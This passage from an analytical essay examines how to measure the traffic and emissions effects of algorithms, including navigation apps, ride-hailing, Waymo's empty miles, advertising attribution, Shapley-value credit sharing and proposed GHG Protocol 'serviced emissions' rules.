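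minutes. With 900 cars this comes to 46 minutes, of which the driver bears 28 and other people bear 18. Moving another 20 drivers, or 2% of the total, to the alternative route cuts the motorway trip to 27.6 minutes and everyone's combined driving time by 1.3%. The 20 drivers still take 28 minutes, so they lose nothing.

Combined driving time is lowest when only 450 cars take the motorway. The motorway trip would then take 19 minutes, and the 550 drivers on the other route would have good reason to ignore the app. Google's experiment largely avoided this conflict by using only alternatives with similar travel times.

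Traffic varies from day to day, which limits how small an effect a switchback experiment can detect. If each version runs for D days, and a city's average speed has a day-to-day standard deviation of σ, the smallest change that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}$$

Six months gives each version about 91 days. If σ is 2% after adjusting for the day of the week, the smallest detectable change is about 0.8% in one city and about 0.26% in ten cities combined. The 0.35% increase would then be detectable in the ten cities combined but not reliably in any one of them. Google's statistical model also pools information across cities and hours.

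The calculation assumes that the effect of one version ends when the other starts. A driver who finds a good side street on a treatment day may use it again the next day, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are.

The experiment used Google Maps' normal routing as its baseline, so it measured the effect of changing the routing objective. It did not test whether navigation apps improve traffic compared with having none.

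The study also leaves open whether total fuel use fell. Arora and Kreidieh report speeds and fuel rates but not total distance, and an alternative route can be longer even if it takes the same time. If the ratio of fuel-rate improvement to speed improvement was the same on all affected segments as on the targeted ones, fuel rates across all affected segments fell by 0.09 to 0.18%. If the detours had made 2% of all trips 5% longer, total distance would have risen by 0.1%, enough to cancel more than half of that saving and possibly all of it. The true increase is probably smaller, because many drivers don't use Google Maps, but only a figure for total distance would settle the question. Daily switching also can't show whether people drive more once traffic improves, since they rarely change their habits overnight.

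There is little evidence about how rerouting affects residents of the streets that receive the diverted traffic. In Atlanta, Google moved cars from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh say that such roads maintained higher speeds and lower overall emissions even with more vehicles. However, their published results are changes in rates, and a street with 5% more cars, each emitting 1% less, would still get about 4% more exhaust. Residents may also care about noise and safety, which average speeds do not measure. Limiting diversions to similar types of road probably kept many cars off quiet streets, but a street-by-street count of the extra traffic would be better evidence.

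### Simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome

A simulation can compare a city with a navigation app to the same city without one. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues did this for the morning peak in three Italian cities in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024). They considered experiments on real roads impractical because a provider observes only its own users, traffic conditions never repeat exactly, and a large trial would need drivers' consent. Google dealt with changing conditions by alternating versions for months, and partly made up for not observing other drivers by measuring speeds on roads that everybody uses, but Arora and Kreidieh do not discuss consent.

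The researchers used GPS records from 2 to 5% of registered vehicles to estimate how many trips people make between each pair of one-kilometre squares. They then requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom for simulated trips. The SUMO simulator modelled each car's movement through the road network, including queues and traffic lights. The researchers raised the share of cars following an app's routes from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and ran the simulation ten times at each step.

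For the other cars, the simulator imitated drivers' mistakes by multiplying the expected travel time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing the fastest route.

Navigation apps concentrated traffic on fewer roads. The number of road segments used by at least one car rose by up to about 1% at low adoption, then fell well below the level without an app as adoption grew. Major roads make up about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions rose sharply. The table gives the results for heavy traffic, with the 27% for Florence taken from the other version of the study.

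| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in road segments used, at full adoption | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Major roads' share of emissions, no adoption | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| Major roads' share of emissions, full adoption | 36% | 26% | 34% |
| Adoption rate with the lowest emissions | 70–80% | 60–100% | 20–70% |
| Reduction in emissions at that rate | about 27% | 12–22% | about 3% |

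In Rome, four of the services eventually raised emissions above the level without an app, by between 0.5% for TomTom's fastest routes and 9.1% for Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that for most services the environmental benefits vanish beyond 60 to 80% adoption. That conclusion is too strong for Florence and Milan, where the benefits mostly levelled off or shrank. In Florence the apps sent cars to a main road with spare capacity, while in Rome they sent them to roads that were already busy, which may explain the difference.

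TomTom's eco-routing, which considers fuel use as well as time, followed much the same pattern. A route that saves fuel for one car can still add to a queue when thousands of cars take it. The researchers also simulated a grid of identical streets. With a single stream of cars, emissions kept falling as more drivers followed the fastest route, even though they used fewer streets. When two streams crossed in the middle, the benefit levelled off.

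Some of the concentration follows from the assumptions about drivers without an app. Random errors spread these drivers over many streets, so replacing them with drivers who follow the same advice almost inevitably reduces the number of streets in use. The results were similar with smaller and larger errors, but every version assumes that drivers make errors independently. People without an app may also crowd onto the few roads they know.

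The simulated apps also gave routes for typical traffic and did not respond when a road filled up. Real apps use live traffic data and may divert some drivers before a queue gets too long. Cornacchia and colleagues instead expect the feedback between drivers and apps to make concentration worse. Their simulation can't show which effect is stronger because it includes neither. It also holds the number of trips fixed and gives every car the same petrol engine.

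They call their results conservative because of interference, which is fair for comparisons between the two groups of cars within one run. The main results, however, compare whole simulated cities at different adoption rates, so they already include the effects cars have on each other.

Other simulations give mixed results. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) found that users in Salt Lake City saved an average of 1.7% in carbon dioxide and 6.5% in travel time under lighter pandemic traffic. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) reports that traffic improves when 30 to 60% of drivers follow dynamic routing. This broadly matches the results for Rome, but not those for Google Maps in Milan, where emissions were lowest when everyone used it.

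Simulations can detect extremely small effects. The ten runs at each step differed so little that Cornacchia and colleagues could report a 0.01% rise in the number of road segments in use in Rome. But additional runs reduce only random noise. A wrong assumption about drivers could easily produce an error of several percent, and more runs would not correct it.

Google's experiment tested a partial remedy for the problem in the simulations by moving cars from a few crowded segments to many quieter ones. Its success supports the idea that ordinary routing puts too many cars on some main roads. It does not show that the apps caused the crowding, because drivers without apps might also crowd those roads.

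### San Francisco with and without ride-hailing

Ride-hailing companies have presented their services as a way to reduce congestion, for example by carrying several passengers at once. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, tested this in San Francisco, where ride-hailing made up 15% of vehicle trips within the city by 2016. They estimated what traffic would have been that year without the services.

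The researchers located the cars using data scraped from the systems behind the two largest companies' apps. The data, about 12 terabytes, recorded the position of every available car every five seconds for six weeks in late 2016. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off. The researchers treated each gap as a trip and assigned it to the shortest path between the points where the car disappeared and reappeared.

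SF-CHAMP, San Francisco's travel model, estimates the rest of the traffic by simulating the daily trips of about 7.5 million people in the Bay Area. The version used here reflects travel behaviour in 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, so running it with the population, jobs and roads of 2016 estimates what traffic would have been that year without ride-hailing. Using 2016 inputs matters because the number of jobs in the city had grown from 545,000 to 703,000 since 2010.

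The time it takes to drive along a road rises steeply as the road fills. The model represents this with the formula

$$T = T_0\left(1+\alpha\left(\frac{V}{C}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where T₀ is the travel time on an empty road, V the traffic, C the road's capacity, and α and β constants. Erhardt and colleagues took measured travel times for 2010 and 2016 from the data company INRIX and solved the formula for V, which gave the amount of traffic that each speed implied. They then estimated how much of the change in implied traffic came from background traffic, from ride-hailing cars, and from their stops to pick up or drop off passengers. The data covered about 7,000 combinations of road segment and time of day.

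For every ride-hailing car on a road, traffic rose by 0.69 cars (standard error 0.07), so each one replaced about 0.31 other cars. The increase would have been zero if ride-hailing had only replaced other car trips. Each ride-hailing stop disrupted the kerb lane for an average of 145 seconds on major arterial roads and 79 seconds on minor ones.

| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing |
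|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million |
| Hours of delay | 64,863 | 79,449 | 105,377 |
| Change in delay since 2010 | | +22% | +62% |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |

Ride-hailing added 5% to the miles driven in 2016 but 33% to delay (the extra time that vehicles take compared with free-flowing traffic), because the cars gathered on busy downtown streets and blocked lanes when they stopped. The study did not estimate emissions, but at 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, the extra miles would emit about 90 tonnes each weekday. This figure excludes emissions from the extra fuel that other vehicles burned in slower traffic.

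The study's main weakness is that it compares only two years, so anything else that grew on the same streets at the same hours would look like an effect of ride-hailing. Uber representatives suggested tourism and deliveries as other possible causes. Erhardt and colleagues calculate that growth in tourism could have added at most about 1% to trips within the city, too little to matter much.

Deliveries are harder to rule out. SF-CHAMP includes the growth in truck traffic that comes with more jobs, but not a shift to online shopping, and the researchers had no data on delivery vehicles. A parcel van at the kerb blocks a lane much as a ride-hailing car does. Passengers take about a minute to get in or out, so an estimate of 145 seconds per stop might include some disruption from vans. Erhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the time traffic needs to recover after a car pulls away,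 which is also plausible.

Li and colleagues had earlier found that Uber's arrival reduced congestion in American urban areas. They recorded only whether Uber operated in an area, not how much people used it or on which streets. Erhardt and colleagues argue that averages over a metropolitan area can hide an effect concentrated downtown. Their own result comes from one dense city with good public transport and may not apply elsewhere.

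The standard errors above do not include mistakes in SF-CHAMP, so they make the method look more sensitive than it is. Comparing the fitted model with measured travel times gives a rough indication of the wider error. Measured delay rose by 69%, 7 percentage points more than in the model. Ride-hailing accounts for 40 points of the modelled increase, far more than this gap. But a fleet one-tenth the size might have added only about 4 points, which would be hard to distinguish from model error.

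### Waymo's empty miles

California requires robotaxi operators to report their mileage, so part of the cars' physical effect is on record. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed more than 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo's cars carried a passenger on 53.6% of those miles. For the rest, they were driving to a confirmed pickup, repositioning, or waiting for a request.

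The share of miles driven with a passenger was 36% in the first month of commercial service. It rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025. Over the whole period, empty driving fell from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8. The share of miles spent driving to pickups declined slowly but steadily, while the share spent repositioning or waiting fluctuated without a clear trend.

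Passenger trips became longer in late 2025 as Waymo expanded into suburbs and onto freeways, but this hardly changed the overall share. The pattern may have shifted again since then. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that California ordered Waymo to suspend freeway service in November 2026, after one of its cars failed to recognize a police blockade.

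These records are a full count, so they have no sampling error. They imply an average trip of about 3.4 miles with 1.4 passengers. Waymo's savings estimate assumes 4.4 miles and 1.5 passengers, though it may cover other states and months.

Abdelhalim cites an estimate that human-driven ride-hailing cars travel empty for more than 40% of their miles, close to Waymo's recent 43 to 45%. A report by a Hunter College research programme and the campaign group Open Plans is less favourable to Waymo. According to Streetsblog NYC, which shares a parent company with Open Plans, Waymo drives 0.71 empty miles in California for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York. This means about 42% of Waymo's miles are empty, and 33% of the New York services' miles.

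Waymo drives 14.8% more total miles per passenger mile than human drivers in New York, and 45% more empty miles per passenger mile. Streetsblog NYC mistakenly describes the 14.8% as the difference in the rate of empty driving. Some of the gap could be due to location, since Waymo's figures come from outside New York. Drivers in a dense city may find their next passenger nearby.

A comparison within San Francisco would be better, but the available figures use different definitions. Erhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of ride-hailing miles there were out of service in 2016. The scraped data no longer showed a car once its driver accepted a ride, so this figure probably excludes the drive to the pickup, which Waymo's figure counts as empty. It may also exclude drivers' commutes, and 70% of the drivers lived outside the city. For New York, they cite an estimate of about 50%, compared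 with 33% in the newer report. The estimates vary so much that it is unclear whether robotaxis drive empty more than human-driven cars do.

### The dispatch algorithm and the service it runs

Empty miles are an imperfect measure of how well a dispatch algorithm works because they also depend on how many people want rides and where they are. Waymo's trips grew by about 15% a month during Abdelhalim's study period. With more cars and more riders, the nearest car is usually closer, even if the software stays the same. Abdelhalim considers this the likely reason for the decline in miles driven to pickups.

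A city could also change the number of miles robotaxis drive empty through its parking rules alone. Robotaxis in California spend roughly 58% of their empty time parked, according to the Hunter College report. It estimates that robotaxis in New York would drive about 62,000 more miles a day if they could park for only 25% of their empty time. Waymo agrees that kerb space is important for reducing empty driving, and says its empty driving is decreasing as it uses its fleet more efficiently.

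A company could isolate the algorithm's effect by alternating between two versions of it with the same cars, prices and service area. It would have to discard the data from the first hour or so after each switch, because the cars would still be where the other version had left them. If empty miles per trip vary by 3% from day to day, four weeks of alternating days would be enough to detect a change of about 3%. Regulators could ask for such a test, since the company already records the mileage.

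Such a test can't measure the effect of the service itself. Suppose passengers travel 100 miles in robotaxis that are occupied for 56% of their mileage, so the cars drive 179 miles in total. Suppose also that half the passenger miles replace trips in private cars, and that without the service, passengers would have walked, cycled, used public transport or not travelled for the other half. This is in line with surveys cited by Erhardt and colleagues, in which 43 to 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced walking, cycling or public transport or would not have been made. The service then adds 129 miles of traffic, made up of 79 empty miles and 50 miles with passengers who would not otherwise have been in a car.

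An algorithm that raised the occupied share to 65% would remove about 25 of the 129 miles. One that eliminated empty driving would still leave 50 of them. A switchback test of the dispatch algorithm could detect the 25-mile saving but not the 50 miles, because they would be the same under both versions. Measuring those miles requires evidence about what passengers would have done without the service, or a reconstruction like the one for San Francisco.

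### When an effect is too small to observe

A parcel carrier's route planner has a much smaller effect on other traffic than a citywide ride-hailing service. If the carrier's vans make up 1% of a city's traffic, a new planner that shortens their routes by 5% directly reduces total traffic by only 0.05%. The carrier can measure its own saving fairly easily by introducing the planner at some depots before others and comparing their mileage records. Interference is a minor problem for that comparison, because vans from one depot barely affect how far vans from another have to drive.

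For everyone else, traffic falls by only 0.05%. The formula for travel time gives an estimate of what this is worth. A small relative change in traffic on a road running at capacity (V = C) changes travel time by

$$\frac{dT}{T} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{1+\alpha}\,\frac{dV}{V}$$

With the common textbook values α = 0.15 and β = 4, travel times fall by about 0.026%, or 0.3 seconds on a 20-minute trip. Detecting this effect with the precision estimated above for Google's experiment would require ten cities to alternate between the two planners for about 50 years.

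Even a tiny percentage saving can add up to a meaningful total across a city. Vehicles in San Francisco spent about 266,000 hours on the road each weekday in 2016. If all the roads had been running at capacity, a saving of 0.026% would have been worth about 70 vehicle-hours a day. Investigators have to calculate such a figure rather than observe it, using a formula that other researchers fitted to much larger changes in traffic. The result depends strongly on how full the roads are, and at 70% of capacity the same formula gives a saving in travel time only about a quarter as large.

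## Dividing one effect among many contributors

A recommender is rarely the only cause of a purchase. Someone may buy a jacket because the shop recommended it, an advert offered a discount and the carrier promised next-day delivery. A holdout test can measure the recommender's causal effect by showing how many fewer jackets the shop would sell without it. But an experiment alone cannot determine how many of the sales to attribute to the recommender, because somebody has to choose a rule for dividing them among the contributors.

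### A recommender, a discount advert and fast delivery

In an invented shop, a recommender (R), a discount advert (D) and fast delivery (F) produce these extra sales, compared with having none of them:

| Active contributors | Extra sales |
|---|---|
| R | 10 |
| D | 20 |
| F | 0 |
| R and D | 50 |
| R and F | 20 |
| D and F | 30 |
| R, D and F | 90 |

The "but for" effect of a contributor is the number of sales the shop would lose by removing it and keeping the others. Without the recommender, the advert and fast delivery would add 30 sales instead of 90, so the recommender's but-for effect is 60. The same calculation gives 70 for the advert and 40 for fast delivery, which brings the total to 170. If three teams each tested their own product, they could all report correct results and together claim nearly twice the sales that the shop gained.

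The sum is too high because some sales need more than one contributor. The recommender (R) alone sells 10 and the advert (D) alone sells 20, but together they sell 50, so 20 sales need both. Similar subtractions show that 10 sales need R and F, 10 need D and F, and 20 need all three. A sale is lost if any contributor it needs is removed, so adding the but-for effects counts that sale once for each contributor it needs. The 30 sales that need one contributor count once, the 40 that need two count twice, and the 20 that need all three count three times, which makes 170.

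But-for effects can also add up to less than the total effect. Suppose an email and a banner advertise the same offer, and either one alone would have persuaded the 10 people who bought. Removing only the email or only the banner would lose no sales, so each has a but-for effect of zero, even though removing both would lose all 10 sales.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 whose shares always add up to the total. It introduces the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds when it arrives. For a contributor i in a group N of n contributors, the Shapley value is

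$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where S is a set of contributors already present, |S| is their number, and v(S) is what they achieve together. Three contributors can arrive in six orders. The recommender adds 10 sales in the two orders where it comes first, 30 when it follows only the advert, 20 when it follows only fast delivery, and 60 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 190/6, or 31.7.

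The rule has the same result as dividing each sale equally among the contributors it needs:

| What the sale needs | Sales | R's share | D's share | F's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 10 | | |
| D | 20 | | 20 | |
| R and D | 20 | 10 | 10 | |
| R and F | 10 | 5 | | 5 |
| D and F | 10 | | 5 | 5 |
| R, D and F | 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Total | 90 | 31.7 | 41.7 | 16.7 |

### What the Shapley shares assume

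Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, contributors with identical effects get identical shares, and a contributor that never changes anything gets nothing. When two results are added together, each contributor's share of the sum equals its shares of the two results added together. Adopting these conditions is a choice, even though they sound fair. When a sale needs both the recommender and the advert, the sales records don't show that each deserves half. Someone could reasonably assign more to whichever company made more money from the sale.

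The method also requires the result that every combination of contributors would produce. The shop would have to test eight combinations, including one with none of the three contributors, and ten contributors would require 1,024. A test that hides the recommender while the advert and fast delivery continue gives only the figure of 60.

The shares also depend on who is listed as a contributor. None of the sales would have happened without a customer. If the customer counts as a fourth contributor, the customer's share is 33.3 sales, and the recommender's falls from 31.7 to 20 even though the recommender does nothing differently. Haider and colleagues argued that it may be as fair to attribute emissions to a platform as to its user. An analyst has to take a position on that argument when listing the contributors, before calculating any shares.

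Removing a contributor can change the total by more or less than its Shapley share. If the shop switches off its recommender, it loses 60 sales, although the recommender's share is 31.7. The advert and fast delivery depended on the recommender for some of their sales, so the advert's share falls from 41.7 to 25 and fast delivery's from 16.7 to 5. If each sale causes 10 kilograms of emissions, the recommender's share is 317 kilograms, but removing it would prevent 600. An investigator who wants to know whether to switch a system off therefore needs the but-for effect rather than the Shapley value, which divides the total among the contributors.

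### Advertised emissions

Advertising agencies, like recommenders, influence what people buy without making or shipping it. Purpose Disruptors, a British network of advertising professionals who want to reform their industry, has made the fullest attempt to calculate the resulting emissions. In *Advertised Emissions*, Wise, Kite and Essen (2021) define the term as the greenhouse gases from the extra sales that advertising generates. They estimated 186 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for British advertising in 2019, 186 times what the industry emitted through its own operations. An update by Wise, Essen and Ayyashi (2022) forecast 208 million tonnes for 2022.

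The calculation covers 19 categories of advertiser, such as food and clothing:

$$E = \sum_{c=1}^{19} A_c\, r_c\, g_c$$

Here A is the spending on adverts in category c, r is the revenue that each pound of advertising brings in, and g is the emissions per pound of sales. If a company spends £1 million on adverts, earns £6 for each pound spent and emits half a kilogram per pound of sales, its advertised emissions are 3,000 tonnes.

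The returns come from a database of about 400 statistical studies of individual advertisers, designed to measure the causal effect of adverts on sales by separating it from the effects of price changes and seasonal demand. On average, each pound spent on advertising brought in about £6. The emissions per pound come from official British statistics and from EXIOBASE, the input-output database that Roussilhe and colleagues used.

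Cars account for 69 million of the 208 million tonnes, although they receive only 6% of advertising spending. One reason is that cars are the only category for which the estimate includes emissions from using the product. The analysts took driving emissions to be about four times those from production, so driving makes up roughly 55 million tonnes. Excluding it would treat every category the same way and reduce the total to about 153 million. Wise, Essen and Ayyashi point out that including use in every category would raise the total. They describe their figures as indicative.

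They also see evidence of a close link between advertising and emissions in the pandemic year of 2020, when advertising spending fell by 20% and advertised emissions by 22%. But the formula multiplies emissions by spending, so the two would fall together whatever people bought that year. Across ten countries, they found a correlation of 0.8 between advertising spending per person and carbon footprint per person. Income could explain much of that correlation, because people in rich countries see more adverts and also buy more.

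### Sales that move between brands

An advertiser might object that adverts mostly move sales between brands. Suppose two shoe companies each run a campaign that wins 100 sales, of which 70 come from the other company and 30 from people who would not otherwise have bought shoes. Each company correctly measures an uplift of 100 sales. Adding the uplifts gives 200 extra sales, but the two campaigns together added only 60.

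Wise, Essen and Ayyashi reply that this happens in some markets but not others. Without detailed research, an agency is unlikely to know which kind it is in, and it "can't assume the best". They add that reaching net zero requires everyone to take responsibility for the emissions they can influence, regardless of what happens elsewhere.

This is a reasonable rule for an agency deciding which clients to work for, but it does not justify the national total, because many of the rivals who lose sales are British advertisers in the same category. The 208 million tonnes are emissions from sales that advertisers won, not an estimate of how much emissions would fall if all advertising stopped.

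People who don't buy the advertised product may also spend the money on something else. In the earlier formula for recommenders, E = Ns(m − dk), ignoring both effects means setting the displaced share, d, to zero. If 60% of the sales displaced other sales with the same footprint, the total would be 83 million tonnes. Nobody has measured that share for British advertising as a whole, so the 83 million figure only illustrates how much the total depends on it.

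The analysts checked their average return against a study by Deloitte and the Advertising Association, the industry's trade body, which found that each pound spent on advertising contributed about £6 to the British economy in 2011. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the study measured contribution to the economy rather than advertisers' revenue, and a trade body has reasons to publish a large figure.

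Other writers have stretched the estimate further. According to Wise, Essen and Ayyashi, advertising was responsible for 32% of each British person's carbon footprint in 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *The Costly Backbone of Consumerism* (2023) attributes the 32% to "personalized advertisements" alone, but the estimate covers all paid advertising, including television, radio and newspapers. Even a figure for online adverts would not isolate the effect of the targeting algorithm, which is the difference between showing people targeted adverts and untargeted ones.

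### Credited and caused conversions at TikTok

Many companies measure advertising by attribution, which uses rules to assign each new customer or sale to an advert. A common rule gives all the credit to the last advert the person encountered. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, compared attribution with experiments at TikTok, which pays for advertising to attract new users. They ran 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight countries or regions, and published detailed results for eight combinations of market, advertising channel and round.

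In those eight cases, attribution overstated the number of new users that the adverts brought in by 179 to 334%. For every 100 people who joined because of an advert, the rules credited the adverts with between 279 and 434. Put another way, 64 to 77% of the credited users would have joined anyway. Li and colleagues call this the cannibalization rate,

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{Lift}}{A}$$

where A is the number of users credited to adverts and Lift is the number the adverts actually added. They chose the eight cases as representative, and kept the overall size of the error confidential.

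The experiments were too infrequent to guide daily decisions, so the team trained a model to estimate the cannibalization rate on days without an experiment. In tests against later experiments, the model removed about 91% of the error in the raw credits. TikTok then adjusted its spending, and the measured rate fell by about 15 percentage points. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the new estimates.

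TikTok's system also estimates cause and divides credit in separate steps. It first estimates how many of a channel's credited users would have joined anyway, then divides that number among campaigns, devices and other smaller units, using scores that add up to the channel's total. Li and colleagues warn that a single campaign's figure is an allocation, not a separate estimate of what the campaign caused. Cancelling the campaign might reduce the number of new users by a different amount.

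The TikTok results concern people joining an app, and they are little help in judging whether the British estimate is too high. TikTok's last-advert credits included people who would have joined anyway. The British estimate uses statistical studies of sales instead, and its main weakness is that it includes sales taken from rivals. The TikTok results are more relevant to an agency calculating its own advertised emissions. If the agency multiplied the sales credited to its adverts by the footprint of the products sold, and the credits were as inflated as TikTok's, the result would be about three to four times too high, even before accounting for sales taken from rival brands.

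### Serviced emissions and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is the main standard for corporate emissions reports, and most companies have little reason to publish what it leaves out. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development launched it in 1998 and still convene it. Its influence is now partly legal. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) notes that an international disclosure standard requires companies to follow the Protocol, and that more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting that standard or have proposed to.

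The Protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, such as exhaust from its own vans, and scope 2 covers the production of the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain in 15 categories, from purchased goods to the use and disposal of what the company sells. An advertising agency doesn't sell the cars it advertises, so its report may consist mostly of emissions from offices and flights, even if its campaigns lead people to buy thousands of them.

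McGivern, White and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How to Include 'Serviced Emissions' in the updated Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, propose to change this. They define serviced emissions as emissions that arise when a company's services enable, support or influence another organization's emissions. The term includes advertised emissions and the "advised emissions" of law firms. It also seems to cover software that helps an oil company extract more. They cite the advertising agency OLIVER, whose advertised emissions were 42 times its operational ones. Two of the paper's six authors, Wise and Ayyashi, also worked on the British advertising estimate, so the proposal does not independently support that method.

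McGivern and colleagues identify three ways to report serviced emissions under the Protocol. Companies can already report activities that fit none of the 15 categories, and can describe them in words if they have no figures. They can also report some indirect emissions from the use of what they sell, under category 11. That category covers services in principle, but its guidance deals with products that use energy and is hard to apply to legal advice. The most direct option is a new category 16, which the Protocol's experts are drafting.

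The draft in GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report from March, defines a "facilitated activity" as something a third party does, makes or emits that meets three conditions. The reporting company's services, products or infrastructure must have "enabled, initiated, or influenced" it, the company must not own or directly operate it, and the company must earn recorded income from it. Examples include logistics providers, adverts and online marketplaces that act as agents. This would fill a gap for marketplaces. A shop that buys and resells jackets already has to count the emissions from making them, but a marketplace that connects buyers with sellers never owns the jackets.

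Reporting would be optional for everything in the new category except the distribution of fuel and energy, unless an industry standard or a law required it. The draft offers no calculation method for advertising or marketplaces. A company that chose to report would be expected to include the whole life cycle of the facilitated activity and keep the figure separate from its required emissions. It could also publish a fraction of that figure proportional to its economic stake. The working group considered requiring the full amount, requiring only a fraction, or leaving the choice to companies.

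Suppose a marketplace sells a million jackets a year, each with a footprint of 20 kilograms, and takes a 15% commission. Its facilitated emissions are 20,000 tonnes, and its fraction by commission is 3,000 tonnes. If a tenth of the jackets would not have sold without the marketplace, and those sales displaced no other sales, the marketplace caused 2,000 tonnes. Raising the commission to 20% would increase the fraction to 4,000 tonnes even if the same people bought the same jackets.

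The draft has a similar problem with systems that reduce emissions. In the earlier example of a parcel carrier, emissions were 950 tonnes with a new route planner and would have been 1,040 with the old one. If an outside company supplied the new planner, that company would appear to facilitate all 950 tonnes, because the definition depends on whether the software influenced the driving and has no baseline. The figure would not show the 90 tonnes the planner saved.

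### Why finance is easier to divide

Advertised and serviced emissions are both modelled on financed emissions, which banks and investors already report. Investors divide a company's emissions according to how much of its capital they provided, so the result depends on how capital is counted. Under a proposed revision to the Protocol, investors in shares would divide their stake by the company's equity plus its debt, instead of by equity alone. Someone who holds £10 million of shares in a company with £100 million of equity and £100 million of debt would then report 5% of its emissions, down from 10%, even though the company's emissions would be unchanged.

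The rule is arbitrary in places, but the shares can add up to 100% because equity and debt are both measured in pounds. An advert, a legal opinion and a recommendation have no common unit. McGivern and colleagues acknowledge that dividing emissions in proportion would be difficult when several service providers work on the same project. They argue that a provider should count the emissions of a project it helps to succeed, but do not settle what share it should count.

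### The state of the revision

None of this is in force. GHG Protocol (2026) announced on 29 July that it would merge its corporate standards with a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Public consultation on the joint draft should take place in the second quarter of 2027, and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. Category 16 may change before then. The working group unanimously supported having guidance for such activities, but its members did not all agree on the requirements.

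Under another planned change, which may matter more for measuring algorithms, companies would publish separate statements for their physical emissions, for emissions based on contracts such as green electricity purchases, and for the effects of their actions. Until the rules are final, the Protocol advises companies that start early not to subtract the figures in one statement from those in another. The route planner's supplier could report the 950 tonnes as facilitated emissions and the 90-tonne saving as the effect of an action. Readers could then see both figures, although the saving would still depend on the baseline the supplier chose.

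### When several companies count the same tonne

Purpose Disruptors expects agencies to ask why they should report emissions that their clients already count. Wise, Essen and Ayyashi reply that overlap is normal in carbon accounting. When an office reports the emissions from its electricity, the power company reports them too, and both have a reason to reduce them.

Letting each company count shared emissions in full works well as long as nobody adds the figures together. A company's report can show which emissions it has some power to influence, and several companies can influence the same ones. A petrol car causes about 24 tonnes of emissions over its life, according to the 2022 update. If the manufacturer, the advertising agency and an online marketplace all count the car in full, their reports add up to 72 tonnes, three times the car's estimated emissions.

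Overlapping savings are riskier because companies advertise them. Wise, Essen and Ayyashi say that when a client cuts emissions in its supply chain, its agency will also be able to count the reduction. If both announce the same 1,000-tonne saving, readers may think emissions fell by 2,000 tonnes.

The answer fails altogether if the reported figures determine what companies pay. At £50 a tonne, the three companies would pay a total of £3,600 for a car whose emissions should be charged at £1,200. Shapley shares would reduce the total to £1,200, but they can also make the charge too small to change anyone's decision. In the invented shop, suppose each extra sale does £1 of harm, and a separate company supplies the recommender and earns £50 from it. The company's Shapley share of the harm is £31.70, so it keeps the recommender running, although switching it off would prevent £60 of harm. Charging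 the company that £60, its but-for effect, would lead it to switch the recommender off, but charging all three contributors this way would collect £170 for £90 of harm.

### Nitrogen dioxide around American warehouses

Some harm can be measured where it occurs. Diesel engines emit nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can map. The gas breaks down within hours, so it stays fairly close to the traffic that produces it. *Air pollution impacts from warehousing in the United States uncovered with satellite data* (Kerr et al., 2024) combined satellite observations with the locations of nearly 150,000 warehouses and found that nitrogen dioxide was, on average, nearly 20% higher close to the warehouses.

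Healio (2024), a medical news site, gives the exact figures as 17.9% and 149,075 warehouses, with satellite measurements averaged over every day of 2021. Communities with warehouses also had 69.5% more Black residents than the national median. A national average of the pollution would not show that some groups breathe much more of it than others.

The warehouses themselves emit little. The ICCT, a clean transport research organization that took part in the study, explains that trucks bring containers from the ports and vans collect parcels for delivery, so exhaust concentrates around the warehouses. According to slides by Kerr (2024), the team estimated this traffic by relating the warehouses to official vehicle counts on nearby roads.

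Developers often build warehouses near motorways and ports, where the air would be polluted anyway. Simply comparing pollution in places with and without warehouses would therefore overstate the warehouses' effect. However, the ICCT notes that researchers have detected increases in pollution after new warehouses opened, which is harder to explain by location.

These measurements cannot show how much of the pollution is due to delivery software, because the exhaust near a warehouse also depends on the trucks' engines, the number of orders, the promised delivery times and the council's decision to approve the site. Suppose vans cause half of the 17.9% increase, and a new route planner shortens their routes by 5%. If exhaust near the warehouse fell in proportion, nitrogen dioxide there would drop by about 0.4%, probably too little to distinguish from the effects of weather and other traffic.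 The actual drop may be even smaller, because better routes mainly save driving between customers, and every van still has to leave the warehouse and come back.

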